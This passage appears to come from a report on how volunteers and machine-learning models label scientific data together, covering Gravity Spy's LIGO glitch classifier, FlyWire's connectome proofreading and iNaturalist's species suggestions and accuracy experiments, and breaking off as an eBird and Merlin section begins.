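The sum runs over all the classes on the list, so the scores always add up to 100%. Suppose an unfamiliar glitch gets a raw value of −2 for Whistle and −8 for each of the other 22 classes. The score for Whistle is e⁶ / (e⁶ + 22), or about 95%. Raw values of 10 and 4 would give the same score. A high score means the glitch resembles a Whistle much more than anything else on the list, but it may not resemble a Whistle closely.

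Glanzer, Banagiri and colleagues (2022), in *Data quality up to the third observing run of Advanced LIGO*, give an example from May 2019. LIGO had announced a possible gravitational wave and then withdrawn it. The model labelled four moments around that time "No Glitch", one with 94% confidence, although the spectrogram clearly shows a burst of energy with a shape that matched no class on the list.

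The model once had a "None of the Above" class, but the team removed it for the final analysis of the third run. They thought it was better for strange glitches to get low scores than to be grouped in a class with no common shape. The May 2019 example shows that strange glitches don't always get low scores.

Many researchers use only labels with a confidence of at least 90%, as *Poissonian Analysis of Glitches Observed in the LIGO Gravitational Wave Interferometers* (2025) did. The "No Glitch" error would pass that filter. In the Livingston data from the third run, the filter keeps 82% of the labels for "Scattered Light" but only 7% of those for "Paired Doves", a rare glitch that resembles the signal from a merger. Without a gold standard for these labels, nobody can tell how many of the discarded ones were right.

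### How a new class reaches the model

Volunteers can recognise that a glitch fits none of the existing classes. They mark it "None of the Above", discuss it on the project's forum and collect similar examples. *Classifying the unknown* (2019) introduced a search tool that helps them find the glitches the network represents most similarly to a given one. Volunteers then propose a new class, with a name, a description and the examples, and LIGO's experts decide whether to add it.

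The best-documented case is a glitch that looks like a cluster of very short arches. A volunteer proposed it as "Sparrows" in March 2019, and it was later renamed "Crown". Staff at Livingston had noticed the same noise in late 2018, and LIGO's experts called it "Fast Scattering". The old model mostly labelled it Scattered Light or None of the Above. For the new training set, the experts chose 400 examples from glitches that the model had labelled Scattered Light with more than 90% confidence, so a confidence filter would have left all 400 labelled Scattered Light.

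Soni and colleagues trained one model on the experts' examples and another on 265 examples that volunteers had collected. The experts' model labeled as Fast Scattering more than 99% of the glitches that the volunteers' model labeled Crown, and the volunteers' model labeled as Crown about 85% of the glitches that the experts' model labeled Fast Scattering. The volunteers had therefore found essentially the same class, though not entirely on their own, since some had read descriptions of the noise in LIGO's public logs.

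The experts' model then relabelled a sample of the third run's data, changing 42% of the labels at Livingston and 11% at Hanford. Fast Scattering was the most common glitch at Livingston, with 27% of the confident labels. Many of the old labels were reasonable when the list had no better category, and removing None of the Above forced some changes, so the 42% isn't an error rate. But a physicist who had counted glitches by type before the update would have missed Livingston's most common one.

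The team checked the new label on 100 glitches, and the model got all of them right. But they had picked these glitches by nearly the same criteria as the training examples, so the check is weak evidence of how the model handles borderline cases.

### The fourth observing run

The team updated the model for LIGO's fourth run, which began in 2023, but new glitches caused the same problem. Early in the run, volunteers noticed that the model was confidently labelling a new kind of glitch as a Whistle, and the scientists soon confirmed this. Real Whistles had become uncommon by then, so the label's precision must have fallen. Whistle was also one of the two classes for beginners, so the mislabelled glitches went to the people least able to recognise them. The team considered replacing Whistle at the first level.

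In *Hunting for new glitches in LIGO data using community science*, Mackenzie, Berry and colleagues (2025) assessed two more proposals. One was "Photon Calibrator Meadow", a glitch that looks like a field of small flames, which volunteers had found in data from August 2024. The model had mostly labelled it Fast Scattering or "Extremely Loud". The glitch came from a fault in one piece of equipment and lasted less than an hour, so the project decided not to add a class for it that would probably never be needed again.

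The other proposal, "Vibration", will become a class. The model had mostly labeled these glitches Scattered Light or "Scratchy", but 90% of the volunteers' examples from Livingston coincided with thunderstorms. Volunteers had proposed the class in May 2019, six years before the assessment appeared. Such delays, which Zevin and colleagues described in 2023, occur because experts need a lot of time to check each proposal. Until a class is added, the model gives every new example a wrong or vague label.

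Using the model on another detector creates a similar problem. *Automatic classification pipeline for glitches in the Virgo detector* (2026) warns that some glitches in Virgo, a detector in Italy, may not belong to any of the LIGO classes, and that the model's labels and confidence scores for those glitches are unlikely to be reliable.

Adding classes doesn't help when a glitch and a gravitational wave overlap, because both labels are then correct. Gravity Spy's training data for the third run had no examples of this overlap. *GSpyNetTree-O4* (2026) describes a separate classifier that can label both a glitch and a signal in the same image. LIGO and its partners used it in the fourth run to check the data around possible detections. When there was no glitch, it correctly reported no problem in 96–97% of cases.

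The fourth run has ended. *Gravity Spy* announced on its Zooniverse page that it would retire a large number of glitches and leave volunteers the ones with less certain labels. This should save a lot of effort, but an unfamiliar glitch with a confident label could be retired too. If volunteers come across a similar glitch among the uncertain ones, they could still find the retired one with the search tool, which covers the whole collection.

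## FlyWire: volunteers correcting a machine's tracing of neurons

FlyWire, an online project started at Princeton University, asks people to correct a computer's tracing of every neuron in a fruit fly's brain. The aim is to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Unlike Gravity Spy's volunteers, who label one spectrogram at a time, FlyWire's volunteers all work on the same large tracing.

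The tracing begins with electron-microscope images of thin slices of the brain. A neural network finds the boundaries between cells, and software links the areas inside those boundaries from one slice to the next. This divides the brain into three-dimensional pieces called segments, each of which should be one neuron. Many aren't, so people called proofreaders repair them. Proofreaders search the machine's output for mistakes instead of accepting or rejecting labels one by one.

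### False merges and false splits

Segments can be wrong in two ways. A false merge joins parts of two cells in one segment, so the map gives a neuron connections that belong to another. A false split divides one cell into several segments, so the neuron loses every connection beyond the break.

People usually find a false merge by its shape. Proofreaders of an earlier map, the "hemibrain", looked at each segment for anything unusual, such as two cell bodies (Scheffer, Xu and colleagues, 2020, *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*). In FlyWire, the proofreader then clicks on points on both sides of the false merge. The computer treats the segment as a network of small blocks, with a weight on each link that is higher when the two blocks probably belong to the same cell. It separates the two sides by removing the set of links with the lowest total weight. Suppose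 two links with weights of 0.2 and 0.3 form the false merge, while links within each cell have weights of about 0.9. The two weak links total 0.5, which is less than the weight of even one link within a cell, so the computer cuts there.

To find a false split, a proofreader looks for a branch that stops too soon, follows it through the images to the segment that continues it, and joins them with two clicks. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) notes that real branches often end at a synapse, the contact where one neuron signals to another, so an end without one may be a false split.

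False merges generally take more work to fix than false splits, so researchers often set the model to join pieces only when the evidence is strong. This produces fewer false merges but more false splits. As a result, the typical error before proofreading is a missing piece of a neuron.

### Who corrected the map

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents the finished map, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. The map took 3,013,513 edits at an average of 79 seconds each, or about 33 person-years of work. The computer needs only a second or two to carry out an edit, so nearly all of this time went into finding mistakes and deciding what to do about them.

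Dorkenwald, McKellar and colleagues (2020), in *FlyWire*, had given a much higher estimate of 112.5 person-years, based on an average of 135 minutes per neuron. They timed neurons in the central brain, which probably explains part of the difference. Neurons in the optic lobes, which process vision, make up most of the fly's neurons and are about a third as long on average.

Professional proofreaders did most of the work. They included staff at Princeton and Cambridge universities and at two companies, SixEleven and Ariadne. Fruit fly laboratories mainly corrected the neurons they wanted to study. By FlyWire's count, 138 people had each made more than 1,000 edits when the project reached 100,000 neurons.

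The volunteers came from Eyewire, an online game in which players trace neurons from the mouse retina and the zebrafish hindbrain. FlyWire invited Eyewire's top 100 players in 2022, and 17 of them qualified to edit the real map within a year. In that time they proofread 16,316 neurons, according to FlyWire (2023). That is about 12% of the neurons in the published map, but their share of the edits may differ because several people could work on the same neuron.

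FlyWire screened these volunteers far more strictly than most Zooniverse projects, which let anyone start classifying. Like the professionals, the volunteers practised on a copy of the data and had to pass a test. According to FlyWire's blog, proofreaders finished as many neurons in four months as Eyewire had in ten years. But the animals, the tools and the quality of the machine's tracing all differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much faster the people were.

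### Correcting the same neuron again

There was no gold standard for the whole brain, so the team measured accuracy by having people correct neurons that others had already corrected. In the 2020 test, three people, one after another, proofread each of 183 neurons. The median number of large corrections fell from eight in the first round to one in the second and none in the third.

The team compared each round with the result of the third, using the F1 score, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*):

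F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Here precision is the share of the traced volume that belongs to the neuron, and recall is the share of the neuron's volume that the tracing includes. After one round, the median F1 score was 0.99, whether the team measured volume or counted synapses.

For the published map, expert proofreaders reviewed another 826 randomly chosen neurons. The team mixed these with 3,106 segments it had flagged for review, for example because they had changed a lot since someone marked them complete. The reviewers didn't know which neurons were from the random sample, so they couldn't take extra care with them. The average F1 score was 99.2% by volume.

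Both tests probably overstate accuracy. The reviewers started from the existing tracing, so a branch that everyone overlooked counted as correct. In a stricter test, someone would trace a sample of neurons from the raw images without seeing the earlier result. The closest thing to an independent check is a comparison with the hemibrain, which a different team traced in a different fly. The numbers of cells of each type and the strong connections largely matched, but this is little evidence that the weak connections are accurate.

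An F1 score based on volume can also stay high when a tracing misses many synapses. A fly neuron has a thick "backbone" and many thin "twigs", and most of its incoming synapses, where it receives signals, are on the twigs. If a tracing contains nothing false but leaves out twigs that make up 2% of the neuron's volume and hold half of its incoming synapses, its F1 score is still 99%.

### What the map leaves out

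FlyWire's proofreaders concentrated on backbones and mostly added twigs only when they came across them. The published map shows the effect:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average F1 score by volume, after another review | 99.2% |
| Sending sides of synapses attached to a proofread neuron | 93.7% |
| Receiving sides attached to a proofread neuron | 44.7% |
| Detected synapses with both sides attached | about 42% |

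Most of the synapses the software detected are therefore missing from the wiring diagram. Raising the share of attached receiving sides from 44.7% to 50% would require proofreading over 700,000 more fragments. At 200 fragments a day, the rate Huang and colleagues use for similar work, that would take about 14 person-years.

The map is still useful because fly neurons often connect through many synapses, so the map is unlikely to miss a connection entirely. The 2020 paper estimated that each synapse has a 44.6% chance of being in the map. The chance that the map includes at least one synapse is then 83% (1 − 0.554³) for a connection of three synapses and 99.7% for a connection of ten.

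For most analyses, however, the 2024 paper counts a connection only if it has at least five synapses in the map, because the synapse detector sometimes reports contacts that aren't there. If each synapse has the same 44.6% chance of being in the map, a connection with ten real synapses has only about a 49% chance of passing this threshold, while one with 20 has a 98% chance. These figures also assume that synapses go missing independently, but a lost twig can take several synapses with it, so the real chances vary more from one connection to another.

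### Noticing what isn't there

When the machine's tracing omits a branch, volunteers have nothing on the screen to accept or reject, as they would with a species label. FlyWire's users can mark a neuron as complete, but the mark applies to the whole cell and doesn't show which branches anyone looked at. Proofreaders may miss more of these omissions where the tracing looks convincing, if they behave like reviewers in other tasks, who inspect a machine's outlines less often when its confidence is high.

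*Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (2022) shows that human proofreading can leave few large errors but many small ones. After a team had proofread neurons from a mouse's brain, one person spent 18 hours looking for remaining errors in 12 of them and found only three false splits and three false merges in 18.7 mm of dendrites, the branches that receive signals. The annotator also checked 0.7 mm of dendrite for spines, the tiny bumps on which many synapses sit. The tracing had missed 126 spines, about 12%, and added no false ones.

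Damaged or dark tissue causes other omissions. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* (Matsliah et al., 2024) reports "bald spots" in the fly's right optic lobe, where some types of neuron were missing. The neurons' paths there narrowed and stopped, often inside glia, the brain's supporting cells, which may have engulfed the neurons. Photoreceptors, the eye's light-sensing cells, were also hard to proofread. The synapse detector missed many of their outgoing synapses, perhaps because its training images included too few cells with such dark interiors.

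Volunteers found a good way to look for missing neurons in the optic lobe, which consists of about 800 repeating columns. Some types of neuron should appear once in each column, so volunteers displayed all the known cells of one type together, in what they called a "farm". Gaps in the pattern showed them where to search, and the neighbouring cells showed what a missing one should look like. The researchers also used the expected number to estimate how many cells were still missing. Most of these types had between 720 and 800 cells, so no more than about 10% were missing, but two kinds of photoreceptor had only about 650 cells each.

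This method works less well in the central brain, where most cell types have just one neuron on each side. A proofreader can compare a neuron with its mirror twin but has no repeating pattern to reveal a gap. The method also can't show whether a cell that is present is missing some of its twigs.

A computer can sometimes catch people's labeling mistakes. Matsliah's team compared each cell's connections with the average for every type, and for 98% of cells the closest match was the type people had assigned. When the researchers reviewed a sample of the disagreements, the computer's match was correct in most cases, and the human mistake was usually due to inattention. Most of the other disagreements came from proofreading errors, so a cell with unusual connections is worth checking for tracing errors.

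### Turning the search into a list

Automated proofreading saves the most time when it shows people where to look. Huang and colleagues tested this on a map of a male fly's central nervous system. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025) reports that 29 experts spent 44 person-years proofreading that map over three years.

In one task, proofreaders went through a list of places where two segments might belong together and answered yes or no. Huang and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 of these answers and tested it on another 20,000, of which about 4,000 were "yes". Its precision and recall were both about 90%, so it would select roughly 4,000 places, including about 3,600 of the real joins. People could find about 90% of the joins by checking only these places, which make up 20% of the list. They would reject the 400 or so wrong suggestions but miss about 400 real joins among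 the 16,000 unchecked places.

The second task was much slower. Proofreaders received a loose fragment and had to search its surroundings for the neuron it belonged to. Huang and colleagues also turned this search into a list, using the model to score every proofread neuron that touched the fragment. They ran the model on about a million fragments that no person had examined and automatically accepted 200,000 joins. This was equivalent to about four person-years of work and raised the share of synapses with both sides on identified neurons by 1.3 percentage points. Most of these fragments would probably have stayed loose otherwise, so the joins did more to complete the map than to save labor.

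People checked only a sample of 2,000 proposed joins. The team used one proofreader's judgements to choose a threshold with an expected error rate below 3%, which still allows up to 6,000 false merges among the accepted joins. A second proofreader looked only at the joins that the first hadn't marked as clearly correct, so any joins wrongly marked as clearly correct went unnoticed.

Finding false merges automatically is harder, but they often show in a neuron's shape. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) describes software that looks for branches that suddenly change width or turn sharply back towards the cell body. It cuts the neuron there and removes everything beyond the cut. Experienced proofreaders checked its suggestions in a large map of mouse visual cortex. In a study based on that map, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring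 rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025), people still proofread every neuron whose outgoing connections mattered and left the others to NEURD.

Another approach leaves the decision to a person but shortens the search for errors. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025) used a tool that moved an expert's view to the ends of branches, where false splits are most likely. The expert also reviewed the shapes of 18,667 axons, the branches that carry outgoing signals, for signs of false merges. *Probe-EM* (2026) adds automatic checks for false splits to a similar viewer, without training a model on proofreaders' decisions.

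*Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER* reports the largest saving in proofreading time, using a system that judges whether the shapes of possible neurons are plausible. On axons in mouse cortex, the system made about a tenth as many errors as earlier methods, and proofreaders could work up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates. Much of this gain comes from giving them a better tracing to start with.

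### How close the models are to human proofreaders

By 2026, models could make many individual proofreading decisions as well as people. For *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) collected more than 716,000 expert decisions from maps of mouse, human, zebrafish and fly brains. A model trained on them matched human accuracy at correcting false splits and recognising false merges. Its confidence scores were well calibrated on data like its training data, but both calibration and accuracy could worsen on unfamiliar data.

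*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models on the same decisions. It used balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on places with an error and its accuracy on places without one, so guessing scores 50%. Without examples or extra training, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored between 57% and 65% on fly neurons. After training on expert decisions from all four species, a much smaller model, Gemma 4 12B, reached 95.0% on false splits and 90.9% on false merges. A version trained only on mouse and fly data scored 77.3% on false merges in human tissue and 82.7% in zebrafish.

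These tests are easier than proofreading a whole brain, because they use places that experts had already edited and comparable places that they hadn't. Errors are much rarer in a real map, so precision would fall, as it did with rare foxes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 places contain a false merge, and a model is right 91% of the time whether or not a place contains one. It will find about nine of the false merges and raise about 89 false alarms. A person would then have to check roughly 98 places instead of 1,000, but automatically cutting at all of them would damage far more neurons than it repaired.

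## iNaturalist: species suggestions that volunteers confirm

iNaturalist is a website and app for recording wild plants, animals and fungi. Its users see the computer's suggestions while they are still deciding what to call an organism, whereas FlyWire's proofreaders look for mistakes in a tracing the computer has already finished. Users can accept a suggested species with one tap, and one other person's agreement is usually enough to give the record the site's highest grade.

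### From photograph to Research Grade

A user uploads a photograph, normally with a date and a place. The app lists species or broader groups that the photograph might show, and the user picks one, types in another name or leaves the name blank. Each name a person adds is called an identification. Other users can agree with it or propose a different one.

One model suggests species from the photograph, and another, the geomodel, adjusts the suggestions according to where the user took it. The version announced in January 2026 covers 112,613 species and groups (Scott Loarie, *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa*, 2026). iNaturalist adds a species to the model once it has around 100 photographs and 60 observations, and releases a new version every month or two. An early example shows why location matters. In *AI bad fail* (2017), a user called cray man complained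 that the software had suggested a New Zealand cicada for an empty cicada shell in Ohio, and that the observer had accepted it. Loarie replied that the model could then suggest only about 20,000 species.

A record becomes "Research Grade" when at least two people have identified it and more than two-thirds of the identifications agree on a species, so three out of four is enough but two out of three isn't. The record also needs a date, a location and a photograph or sound, and the organism must be wild. A broader name, such as "flies", doesn't count against a species unless the person who adds it explicitly disagrees with the species identification. If users vote that a record can't be identified any further, it can become Research Grade with a name broader than a species but more specific than a family.

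Records that meet the other conditions but lack enough agreement stay in a queue called "Needs ID", which few people work through. In January 2022 iNaturalist had 2.5 million users, of whom 92% only uploaded observations, 7% both uploaded and identified them, and fewer than 1% only identified them, according to iDiv (2022), a German biodiversity research centre.

### One suggestion, two votes

Suppose someone photographs a greenish fly. The app's first suggestion is the common green bottle, and the observer, who knows little about flies, accepts it. A second user, who isn't sure either, runs the same software, gets the same suggestion and agrees. The record now has two matching identifications and becomes Research Grade, although neither user recognised the fly.

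The software's suggestions partly depend on the identifications a record already has, according to a reply under iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.11) with 1,256 new taxa*. This helps when a photograph contains both a bee and a flower, but it also means that the observer's choice can influence the suggestions the second person sees, making them even less independent than they look.

The effect on the labels depends on how many second identifications rely on the software. Suppose the software's first suggestion is right for 800 of 1,000 fly photographs and every observer accepts it. Some second identifiers agree with whatever the software suggests, while the rest know flies well and agree only with correct names.

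| Second people who rely on the software | Research Grade records | Wrong records among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 0 (0%) |
| 25% | 850 | 50 (5.9%) |
| 50% | 900 | 100 (11.1%) |
| All | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |

Nobody can tell from the site's records how often people rely on the suggestions to identify a species. Several experienced identifiers say they recognise the species themselves, then pick its name from the suggestions to save typing, especially on a phone. Two people who chose the same suggestion may therefore have reached the same answer independently.

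Double counting can also happen in the other order, when a stranger accepts a suggestion for someone else's unnamed photograph and the observer then clicks "agree". When iNaturalist announced its accuracy experiments in January 2024, an identifier called gernotkunz guessed, without data, that 80–90% of wrong species names at Research Grade arise when observers confirm names they couldn't have supplied themselves. Gernotkunz proposed barring observers from doing this. Another user, also without data, objected that a suggested name often prompts an observer to check the species properly.

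Under the two-thirds rule, correcting a wrong record takes more votes than questioning it. If two people agreed on the wrong name, one dissenting identification sends the record back to Needs ID. But if those two never change their votes, five others must name the right species before it becomes Research Grade again, because agreement must exceed two-thirds and four out of six only equals it. If three people agreed on the wrong name, a single dissenter doesn't remove the grade, and correcting the record takes seven votes. Many of the original voters never return. One identifier complained about difficult records from organised recording events, left by people who stopped using the site years ago.

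### Estimating how many records are right

iNaturalist has tried several times to measure how often its records are correct. In a 2017 trial, experts supplied more than 3,000 identifications and 92% of the sampled records matched them, according to iNaturalist's *Identification quality experiment update*.

The current series began in January 2024 with 1,000 randomly chosen observations. To check them, iNaturalist looked for "validators" among its users who had made at least three "improving" identifications of the species or group in question, meaning they were the first to suggest that name and others later agreed. The team tried to find five validators per observation and asked each to add the most specific name they were sure of. An observation counted as correct if the validator's name matched the existing one or was more specific, incorrect if the validator disagreed, and uncertain if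 the validator gave a broader name that left the question open.

Of the 1,232 people invited, 887 took part, and an average of four checked each observation. iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!* reports that 95% of the 534 Research Grade records were correct, 3% were uncertain and 2% were incorrect. When the sample also included records that still needed identification, 90% were correct and 5% were incorrect.

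Only 13 of the Research Grade records were incorrect. In eight, validators chose a different species or group. In three, they thought the photograph didn't justify such a precise name. The other two combined photographs of different organisms in one record. iNaturalist has since added a way to flag such records, and estimated that the site had about 350,000 of them.

iNaturalist held about 108 million Research Grade records at the time, so an error rate of 2.4% (13 of 534) would correspond to about 2.6 million wrong records. With a sample of this size, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.4 million, even if the validators made no mistakes.

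In February 2024 iNaturalist repeated the experiment with another 1,000 observations. Many of the first validators had received species from unfamiliar parts of the world, so this time their three qualifying identifications had to come from the same continent as the record. Estimated accuracy was 97% for Research Grade observations and 79% for Needs ID observations.

The third experiment used 10,000 observations and more than 2,750 validators, and iNaturalist (2024) again estimated that 95% of Research Grade observations were accurate. Botany One's *The wisdom of green-thumbed crowds brings expertise to Western Australia* describes an outside check of plant records from three national parks, in which 50 experts judged 97% of the Research Grade records accurate.

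### Which records are less reliable

The average mostly reflects common, easily recognised species, such as mallards and monarch butterflies, because people upload so many photos of them. The confidence intervals show that the first two experiments were far too small to support firm conclusions about other species.

| Research Grade records in the first two experiments | Number checked | Share correct | 95% confidence interval |
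|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,109 | 96% | 94–97% |
| Fungi | 19 | 95% | 74–100% |
| African insects with under 1,000 observations per species | 5 | 60% | 15–95% |

A user pointed out that nine of the 12 animal species in the first experiment's African sample were unmistakable. An ecologist studying African insects that are hard to identify can't learn much from a figure based on such animals.

The third experiment gave clearer results for some groups of common species, meaning those with at least 100 observations. Observations of common plants, insects and birds in North America and Europe were more than 90% accurate. For common European fungi, the estimate was 81%, with a confidence interval of 68–91%, so accuracy for this group is probably below the site's average.

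The same differences appear in version 0.6 of the experiment, which checked another 10,000 observations in early 2026. Users in the forum thread *Accuracy Experiment* noted that species with 100 or fewer observations were the least likely to have a correct name, and those with over 100,000 the most likely. Names were less accurate for fungi and single-celled organisms than for most groups, and more accurate in North America than on other continents.

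One user also noticed that recent observations were more often wrong or uncertain than older ones. The reason could be that newer users make more mistakes, that people now photograph more difficult species, or that other users have had longer to correct the older records. Another user thought the trend might not be real, since the figures for 2017 to 2024 were nearly level and the unusually good result for 2015 came from just 24 observations. Comparing records of the same age from different years would separate these explanations.

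### Validators could see the earlier names

The experiments' most serious weakness is that the review wasn't blind. Validators could see every earlier identification, including those of other validators, and could also use the software's suggestions. If a validator accepted a wrong name, iNaturalist counted the record as correct.

When users objected to the design, Loarie replied that it was meant to measure the accuracy of records, not the skill of validators. Validators had already shown their skill, he said, by being the first to suggest correct names elsewhere. Another user added that taxonomists who examine museum specimens also see the old labels.

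That defence works only if validators rarely accept wrong names, which the experiment didn't test. The entry requirement was also weaker than it sounds. Identifications of a person's own photographs counted if someone later agreed, even if the name came from the software. The software therefore helped one validator in the third experiment qualify to check its answers. This person received a beetle from a genus they had named only in three of their own photographs, using suggestions they couldn't verify.

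iNaturalist argued that mistakes by validators should be few, because validators of the same observation contradicted one another only 1.6% of the time in the first experiment and 1.2% in the second. It acknowledged that the real figure might be higher, since they could see each other's answers. It also saw no reason to expect their mistakes to make the records look more accurate. But people who see a wrong name are more likely to repeat it than to invent a different mistake, so the bias probably does run in that direction.

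The share of errors that the validators missed depends on how independently they worked. If each would catch 60% of wrong names, four working independently would together miss 0.4⁴, or about 3%, of the errors. The 2.4% of records found wrong would then imply a true error rate of 2.5%. If the other three followed the first, they would miss 40% of the errors, and the true rate would be about 4.1%.

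Some validators clearly thought for themselves. One rejected the existing name of a salamander from Mexico and thought it might be the first record of its species there. Cautious validators also introduced a bias in the other direction by sometimes confirming only the genus of a correctly named species, which made the record uncertain. If all the uncertain records were right, 98% of the Research Grade records in the first experiment were correct.

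A user suggested a direct test in which one group of validators would see the earlier names and the software's suggestions, and another would see only the photographs. It would work best on species that are hard to identify. It would also avoid a side effect of the current method, which adds validators' votes to the live record. If four validators confirm a wrong name that already had two votes, correcting it would take 13 votes for the right name.

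### Testing the suggestions against the records

iNaturalist also uses Research Grade records to test the software. For each new model, the team picks 1,000 such records in each of several groups, all of them left out of the training data, and counts how often the first suggestion matches the record's name. iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!* (2024) gives an average of 90.7%.

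This figure is a poor guide to accuracy on photographs that people find hard to name. In the forum thread *Computer vision performance summary data*, a user reported checking a few hundred recent records of British flies. Among Research Grade records, 93% of the names taken from the software were correct and 3% were wrong. In the Needs ID queue, 41% were correct and 22% wrong, and the user couldn't judge the other 36%. The gap is large, though it comes from one person's check of one group. At the time, about half of the site's insect records had reached Research Grade, compared with about 94% of its bird records, so the test leaves out far more of the difficult insects than of the difficult birds.

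The test also treats the record's name as the right answer. A staff member explained in *Identification Quality On iNaturalist* that the team doesn't compare suggestions with an expert standard. If the software suggests the wrong species for a fly, two people accept it, and the record later appears in a test, a new model will be marked right for repeating the mistake and wrong for naming the fly correctly.

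### A model trained on different photographs

The same records train the next model, so a mistake that two people confirm can become one of its training examples. In a 2024 experiment, iNaturalist trained version 2.11 of the model twice, using the same list of species but a different batch of photographs each time. This comparison may not show how much such mistakes matter.

The team could do this because it uses at most 1,000 photographs per species, even for the western honey bee, which had more than 400,000 observations. It then tested both versions on the same Research Grade records. Their accuracy differed by less than 2% in each group, according to iNaturalist's *Some thoughts on ML accuracy*. The team concluded that choosing different photographs makes little difference, and that it should doubt any apparent technical improvement smaller than 2%.

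The experiment doesn't show whether wrong labels harm the model, because both batches came from the same collection. If 10% of the photographs labelled as one fly really show another, each batch of 1,000 will contain about 100 mislabelled photographs. Both models will learn the same mistake, and the test records will contain it too. To measure the effect, iNaturalist would have to train one model on the existing labels and another on labels corrected by experts, then test both on photographs that experts had named independently. In an older forum thread, *"Helping" the computer vision*, a staff member wrote that the team ran few extra experiments with models because they were too expensive.

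### Mistakes that keep coming back

Users who specialise in difficult groups say that the feedback happens. In 2025 an identifier started the forum thread *Once something is incorrectly in the CV model, there's no removing it*, using the cicada *Hadoa texana* as an example. Years earlier, people had given this name to empty cicada shells, which are very hard to tell apart. The software learned to suggest it for other shells, observers accepted the suggestion, and many of the new records became Research Grade. The identifier had periodically removed the wrong names but eventually gave up, and saw nobody else doing the work.

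iNaturalist doesn't remove individual species from the model by hand, so in such a case identifiers have to correct records faster than new ones arrive. Suppose a species has 400 records, all wrong, and gains another 30 a month. An identifier who corrects 100 a month will need about five months to bring the total below the model's minimum of about 60. If the identifier stops before iNaturalist collects data for the next model, the species can pass the minimum again and stay in the model.

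Getting a species below the minimum number of records can take a lot of work. One user moved about 10,000 records of *Narceus americanus*, a North American millipede, back to a broader group of look-alike species before the model dropped it. Some of those millipedes could have been identified to species, because only one of the species lives at the edges of the range. The user decided that stopping the wrong suggestions everywhere else was worth losing those identifications.

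Moving a record back to its genus corrects the record but may not affect the software's training. A user in the cicada thread explained that if the model includes any species in a genus, it trains only on records identified to one of those species and ignores those left at genus level. Thousands of cicada shells identified only to genus therefore don't make the software less likely to suggest one particular species. *AI training* (2018) includes a related complaint about missing groups of common flies. Loarie replied that the model could handle only a flat list of classes, not groups nested inside one another. The current list includes some genera and families, but mainly those with no species of their own on the list.

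Another user illustrated the consequence with ten species whose shells look alike. One has 100 observations and the other nine have 50 each, so only the first qualifies for the model. That species accounts for 18% of the observations, but it can top the list of suggestions because the model has no better match. Gravity Spy's model mislabelled new glitches as Whistles for much the same reason.

Adding the missing species can therefore help more than deleting wrong names. The software used to suggest *Sphagnum squarrosum* for nearly every peat moss. Once identifiers had correctly named enough photographs of other peat mosses, several of those species were added to the model, and it suggested *S. squarrosum* much less often. A user who works on springtails, tiny soil animals, reported the same thing. But this works only if people can tell the species apart in photographs. Identifying earthworms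 often requires dissection, and a specialist wrote in *Log computer vision taxon guesses* that many fungi can't be identified from ordinary photographs. The specialist also thought that vast numbers of Research Grade fungi were wrongly or too precisely named, which would make the training data unreliable.

### Suggesting a genus instead

Some users want the app to show beginners only a genus or broader group until they turn on advanced mode. Others object that this would overwhelm identifiers. When an observer accepts a correct species suggestion, the observation needs one more vote to reach Research Grade, but after a correct genus suggestion, two people still have to name the species.

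Wrong species names also create work. If the observer never withdraws a wrong name, three other people must give the right one to outvote it. When a share *w* of accepted species suggestions is wrong, the average number of further votes per record is:

(1 − *w*) × 1 + *w* × 3 = 1 + 2*w*

Starting with a correct genus always takes two votes, so it saves work only if more than half of the species suggestions are wrong. Starting with the genus would waste a lot of time for birds and most garden plants. It could well save time for cicada shells or flies that are harder to identify, and it would also leave fewer wrong names for a second person to confirm. These vote counts support a compromise proposed in the same thread, in which the app would withhold species names only for a list of groups known to cause trouble.

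### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 iNaturalist fixed an error that had let some records become Research Grade without enough support. For example, if several people agreed on a species and one of them named a subspecies, the record could become Research Grade under the subspecies even though only that person had named it. Loarie explained that the name shown on a record must now match the one the community has agreed on, so such a record goes back to Needs ID. The fix doesn't affect records where two people have accepted a wrong species name from the software.

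The team also changed how users vote on whether a name can be improved. About 20,000 records had dropped out of the identification queue because people misused this vote. Votes now reset when the agreed name changes. Users also can't vote while the displayed name differs from the agreed one, unless the observer has opted out of community identification.

A trial that began the same month addresses species that have no scientific name. Many mushrooms that people photograph belong to such species, and the nearest named species is often the only choice available. iNaturalist now allows provisional names in one family of fungi, the Cortinariaceae, if a DNA sequence supports each name. Staff create the names for now, and the site doesn't share these records with outside biodiversity databases.

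Other changes are meant to improve the evidence behind an identification. In October 2025, iNaturalist (2025) added ways to flag inaccurate or artificially generated evidence. *Is the iNat directorship taking iNat in the right direction* reports that plans for 2026 included a tool for searching identifiers' remarks, which would show the original wording instead of a summary, and tips for taking more identifiable photographs. In July, iNaturalist (2026) reported that users of its new app could add a remark when they agree with an identification. Someone who recognised a fly by the bristles on its back can now say so, and the next person can check the bristles instead of relying only on the number of votes.

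## eBird and Merlin: machine-identified birdsong in a volunteer-reviewed database

Most records in eBird, a database of bird sightings run by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, have no photograph or recording to check, whereas iNaturalist records usually have a photograph. An unknown number of eBird's more than two billion records began as suggestions from Merlin, the lab's free phone app for identifying birds by their songs and calls.

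### From birdsong to database

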